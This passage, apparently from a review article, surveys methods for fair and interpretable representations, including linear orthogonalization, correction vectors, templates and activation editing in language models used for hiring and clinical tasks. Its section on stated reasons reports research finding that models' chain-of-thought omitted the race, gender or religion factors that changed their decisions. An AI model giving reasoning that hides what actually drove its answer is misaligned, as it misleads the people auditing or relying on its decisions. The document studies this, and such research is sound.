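The trade-off between the autoencoder and the invertible network has reappeared with newer generators. In *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used 1,270 faces from three African and three European countries and trained a diffusion autoencoder to predict sex while hiding skin type among people of the same sex. The model describes a face with two codes, one for lasting features such as facial structure and another for details such as pose and expression. With the fairness constraint, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.6% and the average opportunity gap between skin types fell from 11.5 points to 5.0, about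 the same as the 5.3 that an earlier adversarial method achieved. But accuracy for people with the darkest skin fell from 90.1% to 87.3%.

Skin type is related to so many facial features that hiding it completely made the generated faces less realistic. Hwa and colleagues therefore constrained only part of the first code and let the rest store skin type. The pictures became clear, and adjusting the unconstrained part changed a person's skin tone while leaving most of the face alone. But the fairness figures come from the fully constrained model and the clear pictures from the partly constrained one, and nobody has shown that a single version can produce both fair results and clear pictures.

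Readable fair data have come closest to practical use in medical imaging. *Enhancing fairness in AI-enabled medical systems with the attribute neutral framework* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the concern that diagnostic models learn improper associations between disease and attributes such as sex. It presents software that edits the X-rays themselves. *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) replaces one component with a newer type of network and tests the result on 112,120 chest X-rays. A setting controls the strength of the edit, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete switch of sex or age group, with 0.5 meant to be neutral.

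A separate network was used to test whether the patient's sex could still be recognised. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, was 0.997 on the original images. Guessing would give 0.5. At the neutral setting the AUC was still 0.83, and the network classified 76% of patients correctly. At full strength the AUC dropped to 0.016, but reversing the network's rankings would raise it to 0.984. The edited images therefore still reveal the patient's original sex, although Solomon and colleagues describe the result as almost complete suppression of the attribute.

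The benefits for diagnosis were small. At the neutral setting for sex, the average AUC for detecting 15 findings fell from 0.802 to 0.776. The gap between the sexes narrowed from 0.031 to 0.026, but results for the worse-served sex declined from 0.760 to 0.746, so results for the other sex must have fallen further. Editing out age did not narrow the gap between age groups. Solomon and colleagues also retrained the original component. It barely altered the images, yet diagnosis from them was no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues had reported much better figures for it, so something probably went wrong in the retraining.

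Other tests of removal can make it look more complete than it is. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that a network could distinguish X-rays of different racial groups with an AUC above 0.96, but did far worse after a generator converted one group's images to resemble the other's. The researchers did not retrain the network on the converted images, however, and a new network might have detected traces that the old one had not learned to use. Readable text has a similar problem. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), language models guessed applicants' gender with 63% accuracy even though every letter used female names and pronouns. When the researchers masked the adjectives, verbs and nouns that revealed the most about gender, accuracy fell only to 60%, even though anyone reading the letters could see which words were missing.

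Solomon and colleagues state that their edited X-rays remain readable to radiologists, but they did not test the effect on clinical decisions. They suggest displaying the edited image beside the original so that clinicians can check the changes. This would suit an arbiter, who needs both versions to check the edit, but it would also show a radiologist making a diagnosis the information about the patient's sex and age that the edit was meant to remove.

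## Fair representations read as corrections or built from templates

Most of the data behind loan, hiring and bail decisions comes in tables. A fair version of a table is easier to read if it keeps the original columns and shows how much each entry changed. *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) uses the simplest method, which needs no neural network and subtracts from each column the part that is predictable from the protected attributes.

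### Subtracting what group membership predicts

Let x be a column of data with one entry per person and p the protected attribute, both with their averages subtracted. The fair version is

r = x − [(x·p) / (p·p)] p

The bracket is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of x from p. With a yes-or-no attribute, that line predicts each person's value to be their group's average, so the method simply shifts every group until its average matches the overall one. Suppose four loan applicants have the following incomes, in thousands of dollars:

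| Applicant | Income | Group average | Corrected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, group A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Al, group A | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Bea, group B | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Bob, group B | 20 | 40 | 30 |

Both groups now average 50. A setting λ allows a partial correction, r + λ(x − r), where λ = 0 gives the full correction and λ = 1 leaves the data unchanged. With λ = 0.5, Ann's income would be 75 and Bea's 65.

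The method is fast and works with several protected attributes at once. He and colleagues also prove that in a linear regression, each corrected column gets the weight the original column would get if the model also included the protected attributes. An analyst can therefore read the weights as usual, while the predictions are uncorrelated with group. On three datasets, the corrected columns had an average correlation of at least 0.993 with the originals. This partly reflects the data, since a correlation that high means the protected attribute explained only about 1% of the variation in a typical column.

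Wang and colleagues object that a column related to the protected attribute may also be related to the outcome, so correcting it loses useful information. In the example, if everyone who earns at least 40 would repay, the original incomes separate Al, who would repay, from Bob, who would not. After the correction both have an income of 30, so no rule based on that column can separate them.

Any method that makes data independent of group loses accuracy when the groups differ in how often they repay. Wang and colleagues also aim for demographic parity, and they avoid this loss only because the sensitive attribute in their test images is unrelated to the correct answer. He and colleagues measured moderate losses. With the full correction, accuracy on artificial data fell from 87.0% to 81.1%. Their models matched the best earlier fair representations on the Adult income data, at 84% to 85%,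 and were three or four points behind the best one on German credit data.

A more serious problem is that the method can remove too little. Take the earlier lender for whom 75% of group A and 25% of group B have a steady job, and record a job as 1 and no job as 0. The method subtracts 0.25 from everyone in group A and adds 0.25 to everyone in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 0.75 | 1.25 |
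| No steady job | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The group averages are equal, so the corrected column is uncorrelated with group. But each of its four numbers belongs to only one group, so everyone's group can be read from it with certainty, whereas a guess based on the original column would be right 75% of the time. A lender that approves everyone above 0.5 will still approve exactly the people with steady jobs.

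He and colleagues acknowledge that removing non-linear relationships would improve fairness. In their artificial data, one group made up 76% of the people with one prediction and 37% of those with the other. The full correction narrowed this to 63% and 53%. On Adult, where age was the protected attribute, predictions from two of their five models still revealed some information about it. They tested only whether the attribute could be recovered from the predictions, but a company that bought the data would have all the corrected columns.

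One remedy is to adjust features using each person's rank within their group. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), a paper on rules for assigning people to programmes or treatments, does this to make features independent of the protected attribute while keeping the order of people within each group and each feature's overall distribution. For example, someone with a top income in group B gets an adjusted income typical of the top of the whole population. Ranks help less with yes-or-no features, where most people are tied.

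*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) also removes differences between group averages, but first it turns the data into a long list of cosine functions. Two groups with the same average income can still differ in how widely their incomes vary, and this shows up as a difference in the averages of the cosines. It can therefore remove patterns that He and colleagues miss, but no loan officer could read the resulting row of numbers.

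A corrected income is readable, but it can be mistaken for an actual income. Ann and Bea both have a corrected income of 70 because each earns 20 more than her group's average. If a member of group A and a member of group B both earn 60, their corrected incomes are 50 and 70, and someone who took these for actual incomes would draw the wrong conclusion about who can afford a loan. The calculation requires the lender, or whoever prepares the data, to know each applicant's group.

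### Letting a network propose the changes

Correction vectors replace the fixed formula with a neural network. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Learning via Correction Vectors*, have the network produce one change for each column and add the changes to the original row:

w = f(x) and z = x + w

Here x is the original row, w is the correction vector and z is the fair version. The procedure is as follows:

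1. Put all columns on a common scale.
2. Feed the row into a network with as many outputs as there are columns. The outputs are w.
3. Add w to x.
4. Train f together with a network that predicts the outcome from z, and against an adversary, as in earlier fair representations.
5. Convert z and w back into the original units, so that a person can read a change as, say, −0.2 prior offences.

Developers can add corrections to many existing methods because only the shape of the network changes. A longer paper, *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, by Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022), added them to four methods and compared each with its unreadable original. The differences in fairness were not statistically significant, except when one method was used to rank law students. In that case, the version with corrections did better on one measure and worse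 on another.

The longer paper also introduces a version with two invertible networks. The first, f_all, learns to convert everyone's data into numbers that follow a bell curve. The second, f_p, learns to do the same for one chosen group. Running everyone forwards through the first and backwards through the second gives

z = f_p⁻¹(f_all(x)) and w = z − x

The aim is for every applicant to look like a member of the chosen group. Somebody has to choose that group, a difficulty Quadrianto and colleagues raised about turning every photograph of a woman into one of a man.

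This conversion alone leaves the protected attribute recoverable, because invertible networks discard no information. Cerrato and colleagues therefore train one of the intermediate numbers to predict the attribute, then set it to zero before the second network runs, much as null-sampling does with photographs.

This version achieved the best balance of fairness and accuracy in every classification test, but the researchers used it only on continuous columns. In the 2024 tests by Cerrato and colleagues, it was one of four methods that leaked the protected attribute, and the leak was clear on all six datasets.

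### What a corrected test score means

One of the datasets describes American law students and includes their scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. The protected attribute is ethnicity, and the task is to rank students by predicted academic performance. Three of the models changed the average scores as follows:

| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 37.7 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
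| Adversarial ranking model | 33.1 | 30.9 | 2.2 |
| DELTR, another ranking model | 37.3 | 32.1 | 5.2 |
| Two invertible networks | 39.9 | 50.6 | −10.7 |

Depending on the model, the average in the unprivileged group rises from 29 to 31, 32 or 51. The results can differ this much because the models are trained only to produce scores that make ethnicity harder to guess and still help with the ranking, and very different scores can meet both criteria. A student's corrected score is therefore not an estimate of what she would have earned in a fairer society. Estimating that would require a causal model of how discrimination affects test scores, which the training doesn't include.

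Some of the other corrections have no sensible meaning. In the Adult data, men and women had average capital gains between $600 and $1,300. One model changed the two averages to −$1,873 and −$404, and another to $6,370 and $37,664. On COMPAS, one model widened the gap between racial groups in average prior offences from 0.7 to 1.4, yet its decisions were fair overall.

Cerrato and colleagues noticed that corrections made more sense when only one simple layer followed them, and they suggest that extra layers allow the less intuitive changes. A complicated classifier can learn to use the "capital gains" column as a code for something else. The column then keeps its name but is no more readable than an entry in a latent embedding. Quadrianto and colleagues discouraged this by penalising changes to the original data. The correction-vector method doesn't require such a penalty, though Cerrato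 and colleagues suggest limiting the size of corrections in future.

The odd values are still useful to an arbiter. Cerrato and colleagues propose that developers reject models whose corrections seem excessive or counter-intuitive, which they could not do with an embedding. This is a good use of the method only if someone checks the corrections as well as the fairness scores, because the model that widened the gap in prior offences would have passed on its scores alone.

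### Is it lawful to correct someone's record?

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Cerrato and colleagues argue that this information has to be comprehensible but need not let the person recalculate the decision. A correction vector might therefore be enough, although they say lawyers need to examine the question in more detail. A rejected applicant could see from the vector how much the system changed each entry in her file, but not why the network made those changes or how the classifier used them. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that the network and the classifier both remain black boxes.

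Corrections could also create a legal problem. In the shorter paper, the corrections lowered the average number of prior offences from 2.41 to 2.21 for Black defendants and from 1.58 to 1.49 for white defendants. Cerrato and colleagues raise the objection that this rewrites people's personal history and might be unlawful. A privileged applicant whose test score was lowered could also complain of discrimination.

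They reply that every fair representation alters people's data, and that a readable one at least lets people inspect the changes and refuse the decision. This is a reasonable answer to someone who prefers latent embeddings. It doesn't address the objection that a court should use the defendant's actual record, and it may even strengthen that objection, because the correction vector documents every alteration.

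### Showing the algorithm what fair data should look like

Wang and colleagues have the data owner supply templates, which they call "prior knowledge", to show what fair data might look like. If colour is the sensitive attribute in pictures of digits, the templates are grey digits. For a system that recognises emotions in faces, where race is the sensitive attribute, they suggest blurred photographs that hide most signs of race but leave a smile visible.

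They build on LAFTR, an adversarial system that Madras and colleagues designed for a data owner who sells data to companies that may be indifferent to fairness or may want to discriminate. Madras and colleagues tested whether the data stayed fair when a buyer used them for a new purpose. They trained LAFTR on the records of about 60,000 patients, with age as the protected attribute, and then used the encoded records to predict ten types of insurance claim. LAFTR gave the fairest predictions for seven of the ten, and on average it reduced the gap in error rates between age groups by about 20% compared with a model that used the original data.

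LAFTR was a reasonable baseline for fairness, but its training does not encourage readable images. An encoder can meet both the classification and adversarial objectives by turning every image into one of two meaningless patterns, one for each answer. The templates are meant to prevent this.

Training has two stages. In the first, a discriminator D learns to give high scores to templates, t, and low scores to the encoder's images, f(x). The encoder learns to produce images that score well:

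L_prior = average of D(t) − average of D(f(x))

The encoder tries to make this difference small and the discriminator tries to make it large. An encoder could succeed by turning every picture into the same convincing grey digit, so a further term rewards it for keeping different inputs different:

L_div = average of ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖

where u and v are pairs of original pictures. The full first-stage loss is L_prior − λL_div.

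The second stage adds the fairness requirement and continues training the same encoder with

L = αL_clf + βL_adv + γL_prior

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second rewards the encoder for hiding the sensitive attribute from the adversary, and the third keeps the images close to the templates. The weights α, β and γ balance the three terms. The encoder can depart from the templates where they still reveal the attribute, for example by slightly adjusting the shape of a face.

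### Grey digits and equal-sized shapes

In the first experiment, the classifier had to say whether a digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Wang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits. Colour matched the label in 80% of the training pictures, so it predicted the label better than the digit did, but colour was random in the test pictures.

The second experiment used squares, circles and hearts. Size was the sensitive attribute, and in the training pictures hearts tended to be large and squares small. The templates showed every shape at the same average size.

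| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: group gap | Shapes: accuracy | Shapes: group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 58.3% | 0.539 | 85.8% | 0.227 |
| LAFTR | 76.2% | 0.026 | 95.3% | 0.01 |
| Templates | 78.2% | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.01 |

The templates improved accuracy in both experiments and narrowed the gap for digits. But the digit scores are too high. Since a quarter of the answers are wrong, the best possible classifier should score 75%, a limit that Wang and colleagues also state. With 10,000 test pictures, luck would rarely add even one point, yet the template method scores more than three points above the limit. The test set may have contained fewer wrong answers than intended. The comparison with LAFTR could still be valid, because both methods were evaluated on the same test.

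The group gap is also difficult to interpret. Wang and colleagues call it demographic parity but define it as the largest difference in accuracy between groups. A classifier that called every red digit high and every green digit low would violate demographic parity as much as possible, yet it would be correct about half the time for each colour, so the gap by their definition would be almost zero. The ordinary classifier's figure of 0.539 doesn't fit their definition well either. If the colours were equally common, its accuracy would have to be about 85% for one colour and 31% for the other, and nothing in the design would make it do worse than guessing. The figure would make more sense as the difference between colours in how often the classifier answered "high".

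Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement on digits mainly to the quality of the templates. But an owner who can turn any coloured digit grey could do that to every picture and train an ordinary classifier on the results, and they did not compare their method with this simpler one. Their method would be most valuable when the templates are imperfect, as with blurred faces that still reveal some information about race, but they did not test such a case in either experiment.

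Wang and colleagues judged by eye that their digits and shapes were much clearer than LAFTR's. But a clear picture can still show the wrong digit, because the loss rewards images that look like grey digits in general, and the classifier only has to predict whether a digit is low or high. No term directly penalises the encoder for turning a coloured 3 into a grey 1. A readability test should therefore check whether people can tell which digit the original showed, as well as whether they can recognise the digit in the new image.

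### Who decides what fair data look like?

The three methods leave the decision to different people and suit different data:

| Method | What determines the fair version | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear orthogonalization | A formula, once someone has chosen the protected attributes and λ | Tables, especially of continuous measurements |
| Correction vectors | Training, followed by a developer's choice between models | Tables with a moderate number of columns |
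| Templates | The data owner's examples | Images with an obvious fair version |

Templates make the owner's choice the easiest to see, and an arbiter can criticise a set of grey digits without understanding the network. But the owner may have a commercial interest in the result, and many choices are less obvious than removing colour. Most lenders and courts have their data in tables, and Wang and colleagues say that their method doesn't directly apply to tables because it is hard to imagine a fair row when many columns are related to the protected attribute.

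Two interactive tools let people make these decisions column by column. *D-BIAS* (2022) displays a causal diagram of a table, and the user deletes or weakens arrows that seem unfair, such as one from gender to working hours. The software then generates a new table. In a demonstration on Adult, the share of women earning over $50,000 rose from 12% to 21%, and the gap between men and women fell from 19 percentage points to 6. A classifier's accuracy also fell, from 82% to 75%. The same controls can make data less fair, as when strengthening two arrows reduced the share of high-earning women to 1%.

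*FairPlay* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turned this tool into a negotiation between five parties with an interest in hiring: an agency, an employer, a manager, co-workers and a union representative. Four groups of five people used it on invented job applications and typically agreed on a diagram after about five rounds. Agreement gives some protection against one party's bias, but no one played a job applicant, though it was applicants' records that the groups were altering.

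*Learning Representational Disparities* (Ravishankar, Shah and Neill, 2025) proposes correcting the decision-maker instead of the record. Once someone has chosen which later disparity matters, its network learns how people's actual decisions differ from decisions that would reduce that disparity, in a form that could guide specific nudges.

None of the papers on the three main methods tested whether people could understand the altered data. *D-BIAS* came closer, with a study of eight graduate students and two software engineers. Participants used both the diagram and a tool that altered the data automatically, then rated statements such as "I understand how the data was debiased?" on a five-point scale. They also completed tasks with verifiable answers, such as finding proxies. This is a better test than the researchers' own inspection, but the participants were editing a diagram with a moderator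 available to help. A loan officer or a company that receives only the finished table would have neither.

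## Finding and removing demographic features inside language models

Employers increasingly use language models to screen résumés. A résumé often has no gender column to correct, but a name or a college can reveal the applicant's group. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list over many layers before it answers. These lists are latent embeddings, so nobody can read them directly, but researchers can often find the part that carries race or gender and remove it while the model runs. This approach combines the two uses of interpretability. A person or a tool inspects the model, as an arbiter would, but removes only the unfair part instead of rejecting the whole model. The remaining activations should work like a fair representation, without the adversarial training that many earlier methods needed.

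### Removing a direction

Most of these methods assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If the name on a résumé changes from a man's to a woman's, the activations should shift in roughly the same way whatever else the résumé contains. Researchers find this shift by averaging the activations over texts about each group and subtracting one average from the other.

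Suppose a model has two activations instead of thousands and has read four résumés.

| Résumé | Activations | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong | (0, 6) | (3, 10) |
| Group A, weak | (8, 0) | (11, 4) |
| Group B, strong | (6, 14) | (3, 10) |
| Group B, weak | (14, 8) | (11, 4) |

The averages are (4, 3) for group A and (10, 11) for group B. The difference, (6, 8), has length 10, so the group direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). A résumé's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second, which gives 4.8 for both résumés in group A and 14.8 for both in group B. The edit moves all four to the midpoint, 9.8:

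v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, v·u is the position along the direction, and b is the midpoint. Résumés in group A shift by (3, 4) and those in group B by (−3, −4). After this, the groups are indistinguishable, but strong résumés still differ from weak ones. A cruder version sets b to zero, which projects the direction out entirely.

This formula uses group labels only to find u and b, so unlike linear orthogonalization, it also works on résumés without a group label.

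### Hiring decisions with realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this edit to hiring. They gave language models real résumés, changed the names to suggest different races and genders, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They also tested four anti-discrimination instructions. With a short prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and interview rates for Black and white names differed by about two percentage points or less.

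They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias emerged, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

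Karvonen and Marks show that the instructions fail, but not why. They tested one explanation, that language about diversity on Meta's careers page influenced the models, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. The bias was also hard to predict. Three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no immediately, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates, and an employer can't test every combination of wording in advance.

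*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) partly replicated the result. It tested seven models on the same collection of résumés and found biases in the same direction but of only 3 to 5 points, perhaps because its models always reasoned before answering. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes other hiring studies in which models favoured women, but suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and how the job description is worded.

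Editing the activations reduced bias more than instructions did. Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial scenarios, then applied the edit at every layer of four open models, whose activations anyone can change. The bias fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. When résumés had no names but listed alumni groups, a proxy for race, the models favoured members of groups at Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over otherwise identical candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Editing with the direction learned from names reduced this gap too.

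The edit reduced general performance more in some models than in others. On MMLU, a broad exam, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and the smaller Gemma-3 model lost 3.7. In early trials, setting the direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Nobody knew which candidates deserved an interview, so these results can't be used to assess equality of opportunity. An employer that rents a commercial model can't access its activations, so it would depend on the developer to edit them. Developers have suitable tools. Marks was at Anthropic when the paper appeared, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) mentions a recent tool that researchers used to explain a frontier model's behavior, though not in connection with demographic bias.

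### A person chooses what to remove

Karvonen and Marks had to know in advance that race and gender mattered, and nobody had to interpret the directions they removed. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave human judgement a larger role. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

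activations ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + a constant

Each v is the direction of a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. For any text, most f values are zero. People interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature that responds mainly to "she" probably concerns gender.

The task was to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so nothing in the data indicated whether the classifier should use gender or profession. Kehrenberg and colleagues had used a second set of photographs to solve this problem, but Marks and colleagues relied on judgement. They found 67 features that influenced the classifier, inspected each one, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

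| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A value of 50% in the middle column means the answers no longer follow gender. After retraining, the edited classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. When Marks and colleagues used the true gender labels to choose 55 features, overall accuracy was the same and accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

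So people can repair an unfair model by reading its parts, at least under favourable conditions. Here, the researchers who repaired the model had built the bias into the data themselves. The model, Pythia-70M, was tiny even by 2024 standards, and it only had to separate two professions. An arbiter looking for an unknown bias in a large model would have far more features to read and less idea what to look for.

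### Can people trust the labels?

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 101 of the features were labelled "plural nouns". Shared labels are a problem for someone who wants to know what one particular feature does. They are less of a problem for removal, since a person who wants to remove gender can delete all ten features labelled "she".

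Wrong feature labels are more serious. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied published sparse autoencoders to hospital notes. A feature labelled as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements, and one labelled as being about highways responded to blood vessels and bypasses, so Ahsan and Wallace had to relabel the features using clinical text. Software usually writes such labels, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) calls their reliability an open concern.

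A feature's label can also be right but incomplete. The feature that best predicted a patient's race responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When Ahsan and Wallace artificially strengthened this feature, the share of patients predicted to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in a small model and 80 in a larger one. Strengthening features for white patients had little effect. An arbiter would want to know about this association, which the feature's short label would not have revealed.

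Removing the feature helped with a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the small model to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, it described a Black patient 88% of the time. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. Removal helped much less on more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes. Removing seven or nine race features did not change the racial gap in three of five tests and changed it only slightly in the other two. Telling the model to ignore race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five, though it overcorrected in one of those four.

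This is the reverse of what Karvonen and Marks found. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their methods may also help explain the difference. Karvonen and Marks edited a single direction for race at every layer, without needing to know what else it contained. Ahsan and Wallace removed a few labelled features at one layer, and extending this to five layers did not help. If race is spread over many features, some of them with medical labels, deleting only those that a person recognises as racial will leave most of the information about race in place. The more readable method would then remove less of that information, as with altered photographs.

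### What an edit leaves behind

The example with four résumés was an easy case because both groups were equally strong. Suppose instead that group A has one strong résumé and three weak ones, while group B has three strong and one weak. The difference between the group averages now points partly from weak to strong, so the edit removes part of that difference as well. After the edit, a single number distinguishes the résumés. On a convenient scale, it is:

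| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 0 |
| Group B | 10 | −10 |

Both groups average 5, so the edit worked as intended. But an employer who ranks applicants by this number will put strong applicants from group A above equally strong ones from group B.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. If the groups' representations have equal averages among strong applicants and among weak ones, the group with more strong applicants must have a different average overall, unless the representation no longer separates strong from weak applicants on average. The paper's alternative removes only the group differences among people with the same outcome. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary removal. It keeps whatever the outcome itself reveals about group membership, so it suits equality of opportunity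 better than demographic parity.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that these edits, like linear orthogonalization, leave traces from which non-linear classifiers can recover the attribute. They instead train a network to produce new activations that are independent of gender but from which a second network, if told the gender, can still rebuild the originals. On biographies from 28 professions, classifiers could then guess gender only 56% of the time, about as often as by chance, but still identified the profession 74% of the time. The best earlier method allowed them to identify the profession 56% to 61% of the time when gender was equally hard to guess. The theoretical guarantee assumes that everything else in the text is independent of gender, which is not true if some professions are mostly female, and Simai and colleagues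 warn that removal is "not a fairness guarantee".

A model can make equal decisions across racial groups and still represent race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one name suggested a Black applicant and the other a white applicant. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but the difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer. Amplifying this difference and adding it back at sensitive layers could reverse nearly all decisions of some types. The researchers also had another language model reword the prompt, without asking for bias, until Gemma-3 discriminated against Black applicants. They could not trace the difference to specific features with a sparse autoencoder, which fits the idea that information about race is spread widely in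 the model.

Conversely, removing the internal difference can make decisions less equal. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend films to a user with a fixed viewing history, described as either a man or a woman. In one model, projecting out the gender direction shrank the internal difference nearly eightfold, but the difference between the two lists of films rose from 0.36 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score does not measure whether either sex got worse recommendations, and the edit may have just made the model erratic. Even so, an arbiter who checked only the activations would have approved the edit without seeing that the lists had become more different.

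Tests that change only a name or a stated gender can miss bias that works through other features. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) also test tabular data by having a language model change both the protected attribute and any features it predicts that attribute affects. The quality of this test depends on the language model's causal assumptions, a problem that also arises with causal diagrams.

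### Reading the model's stated reasons

Reading what the model writes would be much easier for an arbiter. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and the arbiter could search this reasoning for mentions of race or gender. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues questioned whether such reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer, and later experiments support their doubts.

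Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of commercial models whose hiring decisions were biased and found no mention of race or gender. They looked more closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and again found none. Ahsan and Wallace found no mention of race in the reasoning about belligerent patients, even though they had altered only the race feature.

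Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for hidden biases. In their system, a language model generates factors that might influence a decision, then writes two versions of each application that differ only in one factor. The system reports a hidden bias if the decisions differ significantly and the factor is cited in the reasoning for at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 made opposite decisions on two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but religion was cited in the reasoning for only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

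All seven models had at least one hidden gender or race bias in hiring, always in favour of women or Black candidates. The system also found factors that nobody had specified, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications. However, it can only find factors that the language model suggests, and the rewritten applications may differ in unintended ways.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned possible biases much more often than the other models did. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, the system also counts denials as mentions, such as Grok's statements when judging loans that applicants' backgrounds were irrelevant. If a model denied using race but used it anyway, the system would therefore not list race as a hidden bias.

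Researchers in these studies of stated reasons usually exposed the bias by comparing decisions on matched applications, which an arbiter can do without interpreting the model. The result may depend on how the applications signal an applicant's demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. A test based on a single cue contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender, and dialect was among the cues that disagreed most often. Karvonen and Marks tested their edit on names and colleges but not on dialect.

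## How bias returns when a person makes the final decision

When a model no longer uses race or gender, its prediction usually still goes to a judge, recruiter or loan officer who knows both. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave online participants a risk score that ignored race. The score raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen call this a disparate interaction, which means that people respond to a model's prediction differently depending on the group of the person being judged.

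### A risk score that ignores race

After an arrest, an American court must decide whether to hold the defendant until trial. Green and Chen built a model to score defendants for this decision, using the records of 47,141 people whom courts had released. Of these people, 29.8% missed court or were arrested again. The model used age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and earlier failures to appear in court. It was calibrated, meaning Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again.

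Calibration is a common test for risk scores, but a calibrated score can still be wrong more often about one group. A false positive here is a defendant with a risk score above 50% who goes on to comply. The false positive rate was 7.0% for Black defendants and 4.6% for white defendants.

The 554 participants each estimated the risk of 25 defendants from a pool of 500, making 13,850 predictions in total. Everyone read short profiles that gave the model's five inputs along with race and gender, since a judge would know those too. Green and Chen picked 304 participants at random to see the score as well. Pay depended partly on accuracy, measured for each prediction as

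reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if not.

| Who made the prediction | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw the score beat it over their 25 cases. The gain in accuracy was about the same for both races. For Black defendants, seeing the score closed 59% of the gap in reward between unaided people and the score itself, and for white defendants it closed 60%. The direction in which people adjusted their estimates did differ by race.

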